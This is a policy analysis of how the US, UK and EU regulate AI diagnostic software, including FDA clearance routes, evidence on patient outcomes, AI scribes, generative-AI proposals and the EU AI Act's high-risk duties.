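Critics complained that the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter than the Act. They included the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, made a similar argument in an article for the American Enterprise Institute. He objected to how the agency had narrowed the exemption because of concerns about automation bias and urgent decisions. Healthcare Dive, reporting on his argument, noted that he was also a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, a health technology company.

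Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that uncertainty about which tools count as devices makes tools worse, because developers remove urgent alerts and specific probabilities to avoid device status, and clinicians get vaguer advice than the software could provide. This is a real drawback, but clinicians also have the least time to catch a mistake when an alert is urgent. The many false alarms from the first version of the Epic model show why such alerts need testing.

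The 2026 revision gave the critics part of what they wanted. The FDA no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth, so a sepsis alarm remains a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

### General chatbots

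About 67 million Americans ask generative AI about their health, according to *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients* (Pearl, 2026). The FDA says that software advising patients is a device, but the software must also have a medical purpose, and the maker of a general chatbot can say that its product has none. None of the examples in the agency's decision-support guidance is a general chatbot, though the FDA has since asked for comments on regulating generative AI.

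Under the MHRA's guidance on scribes, misuse by users does not in itself give a product a new purpose, but makers should consider what a reasonable user would expect from its design and presentation. If a regulator applied the same reasoning to chatbots, one that happens to answer a question about a rash would be easier to defend as a general product than one whose maker invites people to share their medical records with it.

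Aguilar (2026) reports in *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI* that OpenAI invited consumers to upload their records in early 2026. In April it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which it offers for searching medical evidence, writing to insurers and summarising records. None of these uses is a diagnosis, but a doctor can easily ask the same chatbot for one. The American Medical Association wants tighter rules for chatbots and wellness AI.

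### Wellness products

US law also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA relaxed its policy on such products in January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will not focus its oversight on certain wellness products that take body measurements, including some that measure blood glucose.

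JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that references to disease, urgent uses or reliance on unvalidated data can bring a product with a wellness label back under FDA oversight. A wristband that shows its wearer's heart rate during exercise may be a wellness product. If its maker adds software that combines heart rate, sweating and breathing to detect a heart attack, that software is a medical device.

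### AI scribes

Scribes seem far from diagnosis, but they often run on the same language models as general chatbots, according to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. Adding diagnostic suggestions may therefore take little work. The MHRA draws the line at new clinical information:

| Not a device | Device |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation | Adds "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments |
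| Suggests billing or record codes for conditions the doctor named | Suggests diagnoses from the conversation and test results |
| Drafts a discharge letter for the doctor to edit | Decides which follow-up tests are needed and orders them |

The guidance came after a period of confusion. Medtech Insight's *A Brave New World* links to a report that NHS England had ordered a halt to unapproved AI scribes, which led suppliers to rush to certify their products. In October 2025, the NHS's *Latest news* announced a registry of scribe suppliers open only to those with Class I medical device status, the lowest class. Nine months later, the MHRA decided that scribes that only transcribe or summarise are not medical devices.

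The industry body techUK welcomed the clarity in its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed because the decision leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that regulators may treat similar technologies differently because of how they are marketed rather than how they work.

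The MHRA's own example of two identical scribes supports the RCP's objection. A summary that leaves out a patient's chest pain could mislead the next doctor, whatever the product's advertising claimed. The MHRA recognises that language models invent information and expects makers to reduce that risk, but its guidance does not cover the safety of products that are not medical devices. The agency seems to have applied the current definition correctly, so the law would probably have to change to meet the objection.

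### Software that makers place in Class I

British law sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. An independent approved body has to certify products in Class IIa and above, while makers of Class I products declare compliance themselves.

The rules for classifying software come from a 1993 European directive, which predates language models. A device that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Most other software falls into Class I by default. The MHRA interprets direct diagnosis broadly, to include giving decisive information for a diagnosis and even claiming to support a clinician's diagnostic work. For software used by the public, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count.

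On that reading, few AI diagnostic tools should be in Class I. But HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that makers had placed many AI-enabled products there. The Commission complains that this limits understanding of the products' risks and benefits to patients. Some of these products may be in the wrong class, while others may fit the old rules but carry more risk than those rules were designed to cover.

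The Commission suggests that some Class I products may need more oversight than self-registration before use. It also recommends updating the definition of a device and basing classification on clinical risk, with proportionate treatment for products that really are low-risk. These proposals are not yet law and are part of a wider plan that includes staged authorisation.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

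A hospital may train a model on its own records and use it without selling it. In the United States, it is often unclear whether such a model counts as a medical device. According to UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, ethics committees, lacking other guidance, borrow FDA standards to judge the risk of research on AI tools, so researchers may face more scrutiny than a vendor of health record software whose model does the same thing.

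In 2026, Gottlieb proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described the proposal in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, and three experts told RAPS they supported it. There is a good case for a middle course, because a hospital has no sales revenue to pay for a commercial device application, but its patients face the same danger from a wrong answer.

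An earlier warning from Robert Califf, another former FDA commissioner, would count against any version that relied on hospitals to check their own models. He said that no US health system can currently validate an algorithm once it is in use (Stanford Medicine, 2025). He made no exception for academic centres, which have more researchers than most hospitals.

In a rival proposal, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter want Congress to set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to license clinical AI, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They consider licences especially important for systems that set their own goals and act without human supervision. If Congress based the requirement on that independence, a hospital's own model could need a licence too.

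## What must a maker show in the United States, and what have makers shown?

A maker whose software counts as a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The evidence the agency demands depends mainly on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on the market. Nearly all AI devices take the least demanding route, 510(k) clearance. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices (96%) had reached the market this way.

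### Three routes to market

US law sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). There are three main routes:

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | The device is safe and effective, given the safeguards the FDA sets for its type |
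| Premarket approval | High risk | The device itself is safe and effective, normally on evidence from clinical trials |

For a 510(k), the maker chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market with the same intended use. The new device's technology may differ only if the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness and the maker's data show that the device performs as well as the predicate. For an image reader, those data are usually accuracy figures from stored scans, sometimes with a reader study. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that makers have to validate AI in the population it is intended for. Makers can still do this with old scans from that population.

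A De Novo request is for a new kind of device that has no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and writes "special controls", requirements that every later device of that type must meet. The first device can then serve as a predicate for later devices.

Premarket approval is now rare for AI diagnostic tools, but it used to be required for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved the first such product, ImageChecker, in 1998, and moved this kind of software to Class II in 2020. Premarket approval, though stricter, did not guarantee that the software helped patients. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of American mammograms read with or without such software and found that it did not improve radiologists' accuracy.

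### A chain of predicates

In February 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, made by the company Viz.ai. The software looks for a blocked large artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. Two later clearances followed from it:

| Device | What it looks for | Route and year | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT (Viz.ai) | Blocked large artery in the brain | De Novo, 2018 | None |
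| BriefCase (Aidoc) | Bleeding in the brain | 510(k), 2018 | ContaCT |
| BriefCase (Aidoc) | Blood clot in the lungs | 510(k), 2019 | The earlier BriefCase |

The chain went in two steps from a blocked artery in the head to a clot in the chest. The FDA could accept this because it defined the intended use broadly. All three products alert a doctor to suspected urgent cases sooner. A doctor still reads every scan, so a patient the software misses should wait no longer than before.

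Aidoc could not rely on ContaCT's accuracy figures, because accuracy in detecting one disease is no evidence of accuracy in detecting another, so it tested each algorithm on stored scans of the relevant disease. It did rely on ContaCT for the premise that an earlier alert is useful. Viz.ai had supported that premise with 300 stored scans and a comparison of how quickly specialists learned of suspected strokes, but did not present evidence that patients recovered better.

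The premise later proved sound for strokes. In a randomised trial at four Houston hospitals, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) found that Viz.ai's software cut the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. Earlier trials had shown that faster clot removal leaves patients less disabled. But the Houston result cannot be carried over to lung clots, because doctors treat those differently and on a different timetable. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence like this one pass from one generation of devices to the next.

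### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, the autonomous retinal screening system now sold as LumineticsCore, had no predicate in 2018 because no earlier device had diagnosed an eye disease without a clinician reading the result. Its maker ran a prospective trial at ten primary care sites with 900 people who had diabetes and no known retinopathy (damage to the retina).

The trial tested the whole product in the hands of its intended users. Ordinary clinic staff, with no experience of photographing retinas, took the pictures after four hours of training. For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider images and a cross-sectional scan of each retina, and a specialist reading centre graded them without seeing the software's result. Of 852 patients with a usable reference result, the software gave an answer for 819:

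| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refer to a specialist** | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| **Screen again later** | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| **Total** | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The sensitivity was 87.4% and the specificity 89.5%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had set before the trial, but the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 92%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below its target.

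About 24% of the patients in the table had the disease, partly because the researchers had recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar. In the trial, 73% of referrals were correct. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, only 48% of referrals would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom many people with diabetes should be seeing anyway.

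The trial did not measure whether patients kept their sight. That seems reasonable, because earlier trials had shown that treating diabetic retinopathy prevents blindness. The main remaining uncertainty was whether patients would go to the specialist.

IDx-DR also became a predicate. In 2020, the FDA cleared EyeArt, a rival system made by Eyenuk, as substantially equivalent to it. But the special controls for this type of device require clinical performance data, so Eyenuk had to run its own prospective trial, again with about 900 patients. A chain of predicates therefore need not weaken the evidence at each step, though much depends on the special controls the FDA sets when it authorises the first device.

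### How many devices have outcome evidence?

Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to count the AI devices with published evidence from patients. They started with all 1,357 devices that the FDA had listed by 5 December 2025 and searched in three ways. One program searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for the names of devices and makers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Another collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, the public documents that describe each clearance. The researchers then looked for papers linked to those numbers and read the registry entries.

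| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Even the figure in the first row is slightly too high, because the paper's breakdown lists four of the 34 trials as retrospective. Radiology had three trials for its 1,059 devices.

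In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, and 25 trials had 500 participants or fewer. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, and only three reported them by race or ethnicity. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the small number of trials to incentives. Investors value a young company by whether it has FDA clearance, and insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. A trial across several hospitals is expensive, and the company may have replaced the tested version by the time the trial ends. This explanation is plausible, but the study counted trials and did not measure companies' reasons for running so few.

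### What the count misses

The search would have missed some trials. The FDA publishes a 510(k) summary when it clears a device, so the summary cannot include the registration number of a trial that began afterwards. The Houston stroke trial began in 2021, almost three years after ContaCT's authorisation. MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, also began after the FDA first cleared the software it used. The PubMed search could find such trials only if the paper included the product's name and one of the chosen outcome words.

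The method also cannot reliably show whether makers tested their devices, so the figures do not mean that 97.5% of AI devices are untested. Companies rarely register reader studies or accuracy studies on stored scans, and they can submit data to the FDA that they never publish. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed such work and could not open every summary in full.

Even if the search found only one in ten of the devices with outcome evidence, the true number would be 30, or 2.2% of the total. The 0.2% figure is not precise, but outcome evidence is rare under any reasonable correction. The study had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it does not show that AI devices are worse than the rest of the device industry.

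A bigger problem is that the denominator, the FDA's list, includes software that sharpens MRI images, outlines organs before radiotherapy or measures the heart. It would be wrong to demand a trial that counts deaths for most of these products, including the ejection fraction tool that He and colleagues tested, because doctors already have evidence for acting on the result. Time to treatment is a good enough endpoint for a stroke alert because earlier trials have linked it to recovery.

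Outcome trials make more sense for tools that change who receives a diagnosis or treatment, such as sepsis alarms or software that finds smaller tumours. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the 1,357 devices by risk class or by how independently they work, so their data cannot show how many of these higher-stakes tools lack a trial, which would be more useful to know than the number in their title.

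They also propose outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. That would be too few for many tools. Detecting even a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, takes about 4,600 patients by the calculation used for the Penda trial in Kenya.

Two of the paper's examples do not fit its argument. It cites the Epic Sepsis Model and IBM's Watson for Oncology to show the danger of weak validation. Watson's recommendations often differed from those of local doctors in China and Denmark. But Epic's model reached hospitals without FDA clearance, and Watson apparently also lacked clearance, although the paper describes it as cleared. These failures are better evidence of what can happen when software avoids FDA review than of what happens when software passes it.

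### Recalls

Recalls are another way to judge whether the FDA requires enough evidence. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices and linked 6% of them to a recall. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that some of the faults could have been found before sale.

Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were associated with a lack of reported clinical validation. This does not prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies accounted for most of them, possibly because their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

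A low recall rate would not be reassuring either, because a recall begins when somebody notices a problem, such as a wrong measurement or a program that crashes. If a tool misses one cancer in five, each hospital sees only a few missed cases and cannot easily tell that the software was at fault. Recalls and outcome trials therefore detect different failures, and few AI devices have been tested in an outcome trial.

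### The official count, and the missing language models

The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* reached 1,614 devices in its update of 4 September 2026, with the latest decision dated 29 June, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The real total is probably higher, because the agency finds AI devices by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and leaves out newly authorised devices until their summaries are public. It warns that the list is not comprehensive. Most of the growth has been in specialties that rely on images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

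None of the 1,614 AI-based devices uses generative AI or runs on a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Some software built on a foundation model can still be tested like any other image reader. DeepHealth built its chest X-ray software on one, and the FDA cleared it in September 2026 through the ordinary 510(k) route. The software only detects suspected abnormalities and shows where they are, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The maker can test those answers against a reference standard.

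A system that writes a report or holds a conversation is harder to test, because it can give different answers to the same question and nobody can list every question in advance. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive, and some companies are staying away from regulated uses until the FDA explains what it wants.

### Judging generative AI by independence and consequences

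On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on these devices, with 26 questions for the public. The agency proposes to judge risk by both how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes four positions on the first scale. In this table, the first two examples are from the law firm's summary and the last two are hypothetical:

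| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Gives a risk score for future heart disease |
| Directs an action | Strongly urges the user to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares an order for a scan, which a doctor must approve |
| Acts alone | Orders the scan itself |

Adding a disclaimer does not lower a product's place on the scale. For example, if a chatbot urges someone to go to hospital, that advice is just as directive when the chatbot adds "talk to your doctor."

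*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to an international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more independent, fewer people can catch its errors, so those errors are more likely to cause harm.

The scale is an imperfect fit for diagnosis. Because it is based on what the software does, it can understate the risk of a diagnosis that nobody reviews, unless the FDA also takes the missing review into account. IDx-DR illustrates the problem, although the paper does not cover it because it is not generative. It recommends a referral and takes no action itself, which seems to put it in the second position, yet no clinician checks its reading of the images.

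### Testing software like a clinician

The FDA is considering an approach to pre-sale evidence modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised practice. The maker would first run benchmarks of the device's clinical knowledge, analytical ability and safety. According to PYMNTS, the benchmarks could also cover communication and performance across different patient groups.

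The second step, "clinical confirmation", would test whether the device works with real patients, clinicians and routines. Makers would not always need a prospective trial. Lenz lists other options: running the device on past patients' data, running a silent trial, testing the device in conversations with actors playing patients, or having clinicians judge its answers.

These options are far from equivalent. In the study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients were a poor guide to real users. A language model played those patients. Human actors might behave more naturally, but they also follow a script and do not have to decide what to do about their own illness. Clinicians who judge answers from written notes may also see more benefit than those who examine the patients, as happened in the Nigerian study of GPT-4. If the FDA lets makers choose the cheapest form of confirmation, a device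 could pass both steps and still fail in use.

The comparison with doctors also has a limit. A medical exam covers a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners trust it partly because people who pass tend to share many abilities it doesn't test. A language model can pass the same exam and then misread whether a blood test result is within its normal range, as some older models did in the study by Hager and colleagues. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, seems more cautious than the agency on this point. It objects to the word "competency" for a similar reason, and wants makers to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to state where the system is unreliable.

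The FDA would judge the finished device, not the foundation model inside it, but many makers will build on a model that another company may change without telling them. The agency suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite with permission. Filing would not authorise a model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

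After sale, makers might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency's device centre has offered to do this in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

### Does the FDA have the power to do this?

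FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it is not guidance and does not address whether its ideas fall within existing law. Lenz thinks the tests before sale fit existing procedures, but the monitoring may need new powers. Current quality rules require a maker to recheck a released device when the maker changes its design. A generative device's performance can drift without a distinct change, so nothing in those rules would clearly trigger a new check.

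Another doubt concerns who regulates the practice of medicine. The FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors. If software can do a doctor's work and must show competence as a doctor does, it is unclear where the FDA's job ends and the states' begins. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over such devices and expect confusion between regulators. The objection seems strongest for a system that treats patients on its own. It seems weaker for diagnostic software, because testing whether diagnoses are accurate is close to what the FDA already does.

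The Chamber makes a narrower point about the two risk scales, which is that Congress has set the rules for how the FDA classifies a device, when a predicate is available and which route a maker must take, and a high score on a new grid cannot change those rules by itself. The Chamber accepts that the grid could guide how much evidence the FDA expects within a route, but fears that a small difference in how a maker describes a product could greatly change what the maker must prove.

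According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper also does not explain which generative products are devices, how the scales relate to Classes I to III, or what evidence each level of risk would require, so a maker could place its product on both scales and still not know whether it needs a trial.

### What has happened since

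The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, health-care providers and companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*), and the advice conflicted.

Some generative products are moving towards the market. The FDA has granted several of them breakthrough designation, which gives a maker earlier advice and a faster review but is not permission to sell. Harrison.ai announced in November 2026 that its software for drafting radiology reports had received the designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The agency has also let some generative products into a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers talking therapy by phone with an AI voice, so the pilot already applies the idea of replacing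 evidence before sale with monitoring afterwards, though in treatment rather than diagnosis.

On 1 October, the FDA published its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the top priorities include a draft on generative AI and a final version of the January 2025 draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. The final version was on the agency's second-tier list for 2026, which it works through if resources permit, so it is now more likely to be published, but not certain to be.

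The FDA could authorise a generative device before it issues final guidance, and that first authorisation may matter more than the guidance. Covington notes that the FDA began accepting plans for pre-agreed software changes in 2020, years before it issued guidance on them. If the first generative diagnostic tool has no suitable predicate and takes the De Novo route, its special controls will bind every later device of the same type, as IDx-DR's did. The FDA would then have to decide from one company's application how much proof to require.

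## What must a maker show in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

In the European Union, the maker of an AI diagnostic tool assembles the evidence, and a notified body checks it for all but the lowest-risk class. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it in every member state. No government agency reviews the tool before sale. British law developed from the same system and still resembles it. The EU and the UK are both changing their rules for AI, but several of the changes are not yet law.

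### How the EU classifies diagnostic software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and its Rule 11 covers software. Software whose output is used in decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

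Read literally, the rule would put a great many tools in Class III, because almost any missed cancer could end in death. The European Commission's guidance on medical software avoids this by borrowing IMDRF's risk categories:

| What the output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Less serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats directly | III | IIb | IIa |
| Guides the next test or treatment | IIb | IIa | IIa |
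| Only informs the clinician | IIa | IIa | IIa |

By this table, a sepsis predictor that prompts staff to order tests would be in Class IIb. A language model that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes would be in Class IIa or higher, though in the United States it might not count as a device. Nothing in the table falls into Class I, so a new diagnostic tool will almost always need review by a notified body.

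Software that reads tissue slides or interprets blood tests falls under a separate law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has its own risk classes, A to D. A slide reader that looks for cancer is in Class C, the second highest, and also needs review by a notified body.

Some older tools have not yet gone through this process. Before May 2021, makers could place much diagnostic software in Class I and certify it themselves. If they applied to a notified body in time and do not significantly change the product, they may keep selling it until the end of 2028. A hospital can check the label for a four-digit number next to the CE mark, which appears only if a notified body was involved.

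### What a clinical evaluation contains

The clinical evaluation is the maker's written case that the device is safe and benefits patients. It starts with a plan that states the device's intended use, the patients it is for, the expected benefits and the outcomes that will measure them. The maker then collects the evidence, including anything unfavourable, judges the quality of each study and runs its own studies where there are gaps. Finally, the maker writes a report weighing the benefits against the risks, in light of what medicine already offers.

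The hypothetical tool helped radiologists find six more nodules but also led to 297 more false alarms. Its maker would have to persuade the notified body that finding the extra nodules justifies the unnecessary follow-up tests.

The maker does not always need a trial in live care. The regulation defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on health, but it also counts outcomes related to diagnosis, as IMDRF does. Accuracy on stored scans may therefore be enough for a tool in Class IIa or IIb. Only Class III devices and implants normally need a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people, and the regulation allows exceptions even for those.

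A maker can also rely on data from an equivalent device, but the requirements for equivalence are much stricter than the FDA's requirements for a predicate. The two products must have similar algorithms and be used for the same condition, at a similar stage, in the same part of the body and in similar patients. The maker also needs enough access to the other product's data to prove the similarity, and a competitor is unlikely to give that access. The FDA cleared Aidoc's software for blood clots in the lungs through a chain of predicates that began with a stroke alert. Under the equivalence rules, Aidoc could not have relied on the stroke alert's clinical data. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, because Aidoc also had to test its software on lung scans for the FDA.

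Makers must plan how they will collect further clinical data after sale and use it to update the evaluation report. They must also write a safety report at least every two years for Class IIa devices and at least every year for higher classes.

### What the notified body checks

The notified body inspects the maker's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, releasing and correcting products. It also reads the technical file, which includes the risk analysis, software tests and clinical evaluation. It then writes its own assessment of whether the evidence supports the intended use.

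A notified body reads the full file for every Class III device but may sample files in the lower classes. For most Class IIb products, it must read at least one file from each group of similar devices, and for Class IIa, at least one from each broader category. A start-up with a single product will therefore have that product's file read, while a large company with a dozen Class IIa image readers might have some of them certified mainly through a review of its procedures.

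A certificate lasts up to five years. Auditors return at least once a year, make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and must approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which therefore has a commercial reason to keep the maker happy, but national authorities supervise its work and can withdraw its designation.

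Little of the evidence is public. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for Class III devices and implants, so most AI diagnostic tools do not need one. Abulibdeh and colleagues could trace trials of American devices partly because the FDA publishes a summary of each clearance. Anyone trying to do the same in Europe would have much less information, and it is hard to say whether European certificates rest on better evidence than American clearances.

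### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add a second set of duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body, called a notified body, to assess that device. This covers nearly every new diagnostic tool, since devices in Class IIa and above need this assessment.

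*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The term now excludes functions that solely assist the user or improve performance, so AI that only speeds up a scanner may avoid the high-risk duties. A standalone diagnostic tool does not benefit from the change, because it is the device itself and not a component.

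Four of the duties matter most for diagnostic tools:

| Duty | What the AI Act requires | What device law already required |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Document where the training and test data came from, check that they represent the intended patients, and look for gaps and biases | Evidence that the finished device works in its target group, but no detailed rules on training data |
| Human oversight | Let users understand the tool's limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the tool | Safe design and clear instructions, but nothing specific on automation bias |
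| Accuracy and robustness | State the accuracy in the instructions, and resist errors and attacks such as tampering with training data | Reliable performance, validation and IT security |
| Logging | Record events automatically throughout the tool's life and keep the logs for at least six months | Monitoring after sale, but no general duty to build in logs |

The Act's largest additions are data governance and logging. A device maker already has to show that its finished product performs well, but so far it has been largely free to decide how to handle its training data. Under the Act, the maker of a sepsis model would have to check before sale whether its data included too few young adults. This check matters because the Epic model at Tufts caught a far smaller share of sepsis cases in patients under 34 than in patients overall.

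A maker looking for such biases may need information on patients' ethnic origin or other sensitive characteristics. The Act allows its use in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, and the 2026 amendments extended this permission to organisations, such as hospitals, that use high-risk systems.

If the software logs each score with its time and version, investigators can check whether an alert came before or after the doctor ordered the first blood test. This would help show whether the tool warns doctors of a problem or reacts to steps they have already taken.

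Compliance with the human-oversight duty is harder to judge. A maker can add a warning about automation bias and a button that dismisses the output, but the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that being free to ignore a model is not enough to prevent that bias. Only a test with real users would show whether a design feature reduces it.

The Act mostly regulates how a maker builds and documents its system, and none of the four duties requires the maker to show that patients do better. The Act may therefore prevent some failures without adding to the scarce evidence on patient outcomes.

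The notified body will check the AI duties during its ordinary assessment of the device, so makers do not need a separate AI certificate. They can also add the AI procedures to their existing quality management systems. The 2026 amendments also let makers test high-risk devices in real-world conditions under the Act, subject to safeguards, before the devices go on sale. But makers must still follow other EU and national law on testing, including the rules on clinical investigations.

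### When the duties begin

The amendments delayed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by one year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Before they passed, MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (2026) warned that these duties would otherwise apply from 2 August 2026, but that was the date for other kinds of high-risk system.

| Date | Event |
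|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 16 June 2026 | The European Parliament approves the amendments |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council, which represents the member states, approves them |
| 8 July 2026 | Formal date of Regulation 2026/1744 |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices |

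These dates come from the Official Journal, except the date of entry into force, which the law firm Cooley (2026) calculates from the day of publication. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but Parliament had not voted by then. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), 423 members voted in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

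Legislators postponed the duties largely because the technical standards were late. A maker that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations to write these standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Until the others are published, each maker and its notified body have to work out for themselves what counts as, for example, sufficiently representative data.

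Notified bodies already designated for medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. To continue this work afterwards, a notified body will also need a designation under the AI Act. The amendments provide for a single application covering both laws, which should help, but any shortage of designated bodies would affect makers just when they need their certificates.

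A tool already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its maker later makes significant changes to its design. This keeps hospitals from suddenly losing working products. It also gives makers a reason to launch before August 2028 and to delay major improvements afterwards.

### Should device law replace the AI Act's direct rules?

The duties in their present form might never apply to medical devices. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a wider reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023. According to an official evaluation described by Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of Parliament's research service, the current rules have caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays in getting devices to patients. The reform would, among other things, end the five-year limit on certificates and move some software into a lower class.

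The Commission's main proposed change for AI is to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act annex that lists the EU's product-safety laws. Products under the laws in Section A have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, mostly do not, but their own laws are supposed to add matching requirements later.

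Under Section A, for example, the maker of a chest X-ray reader must build in logging because the AI Act requires it. Under Section B, it would have to do so only once the Commission had written a logging rule into device law. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes such rules for Section B products, but it does not have to copy them.

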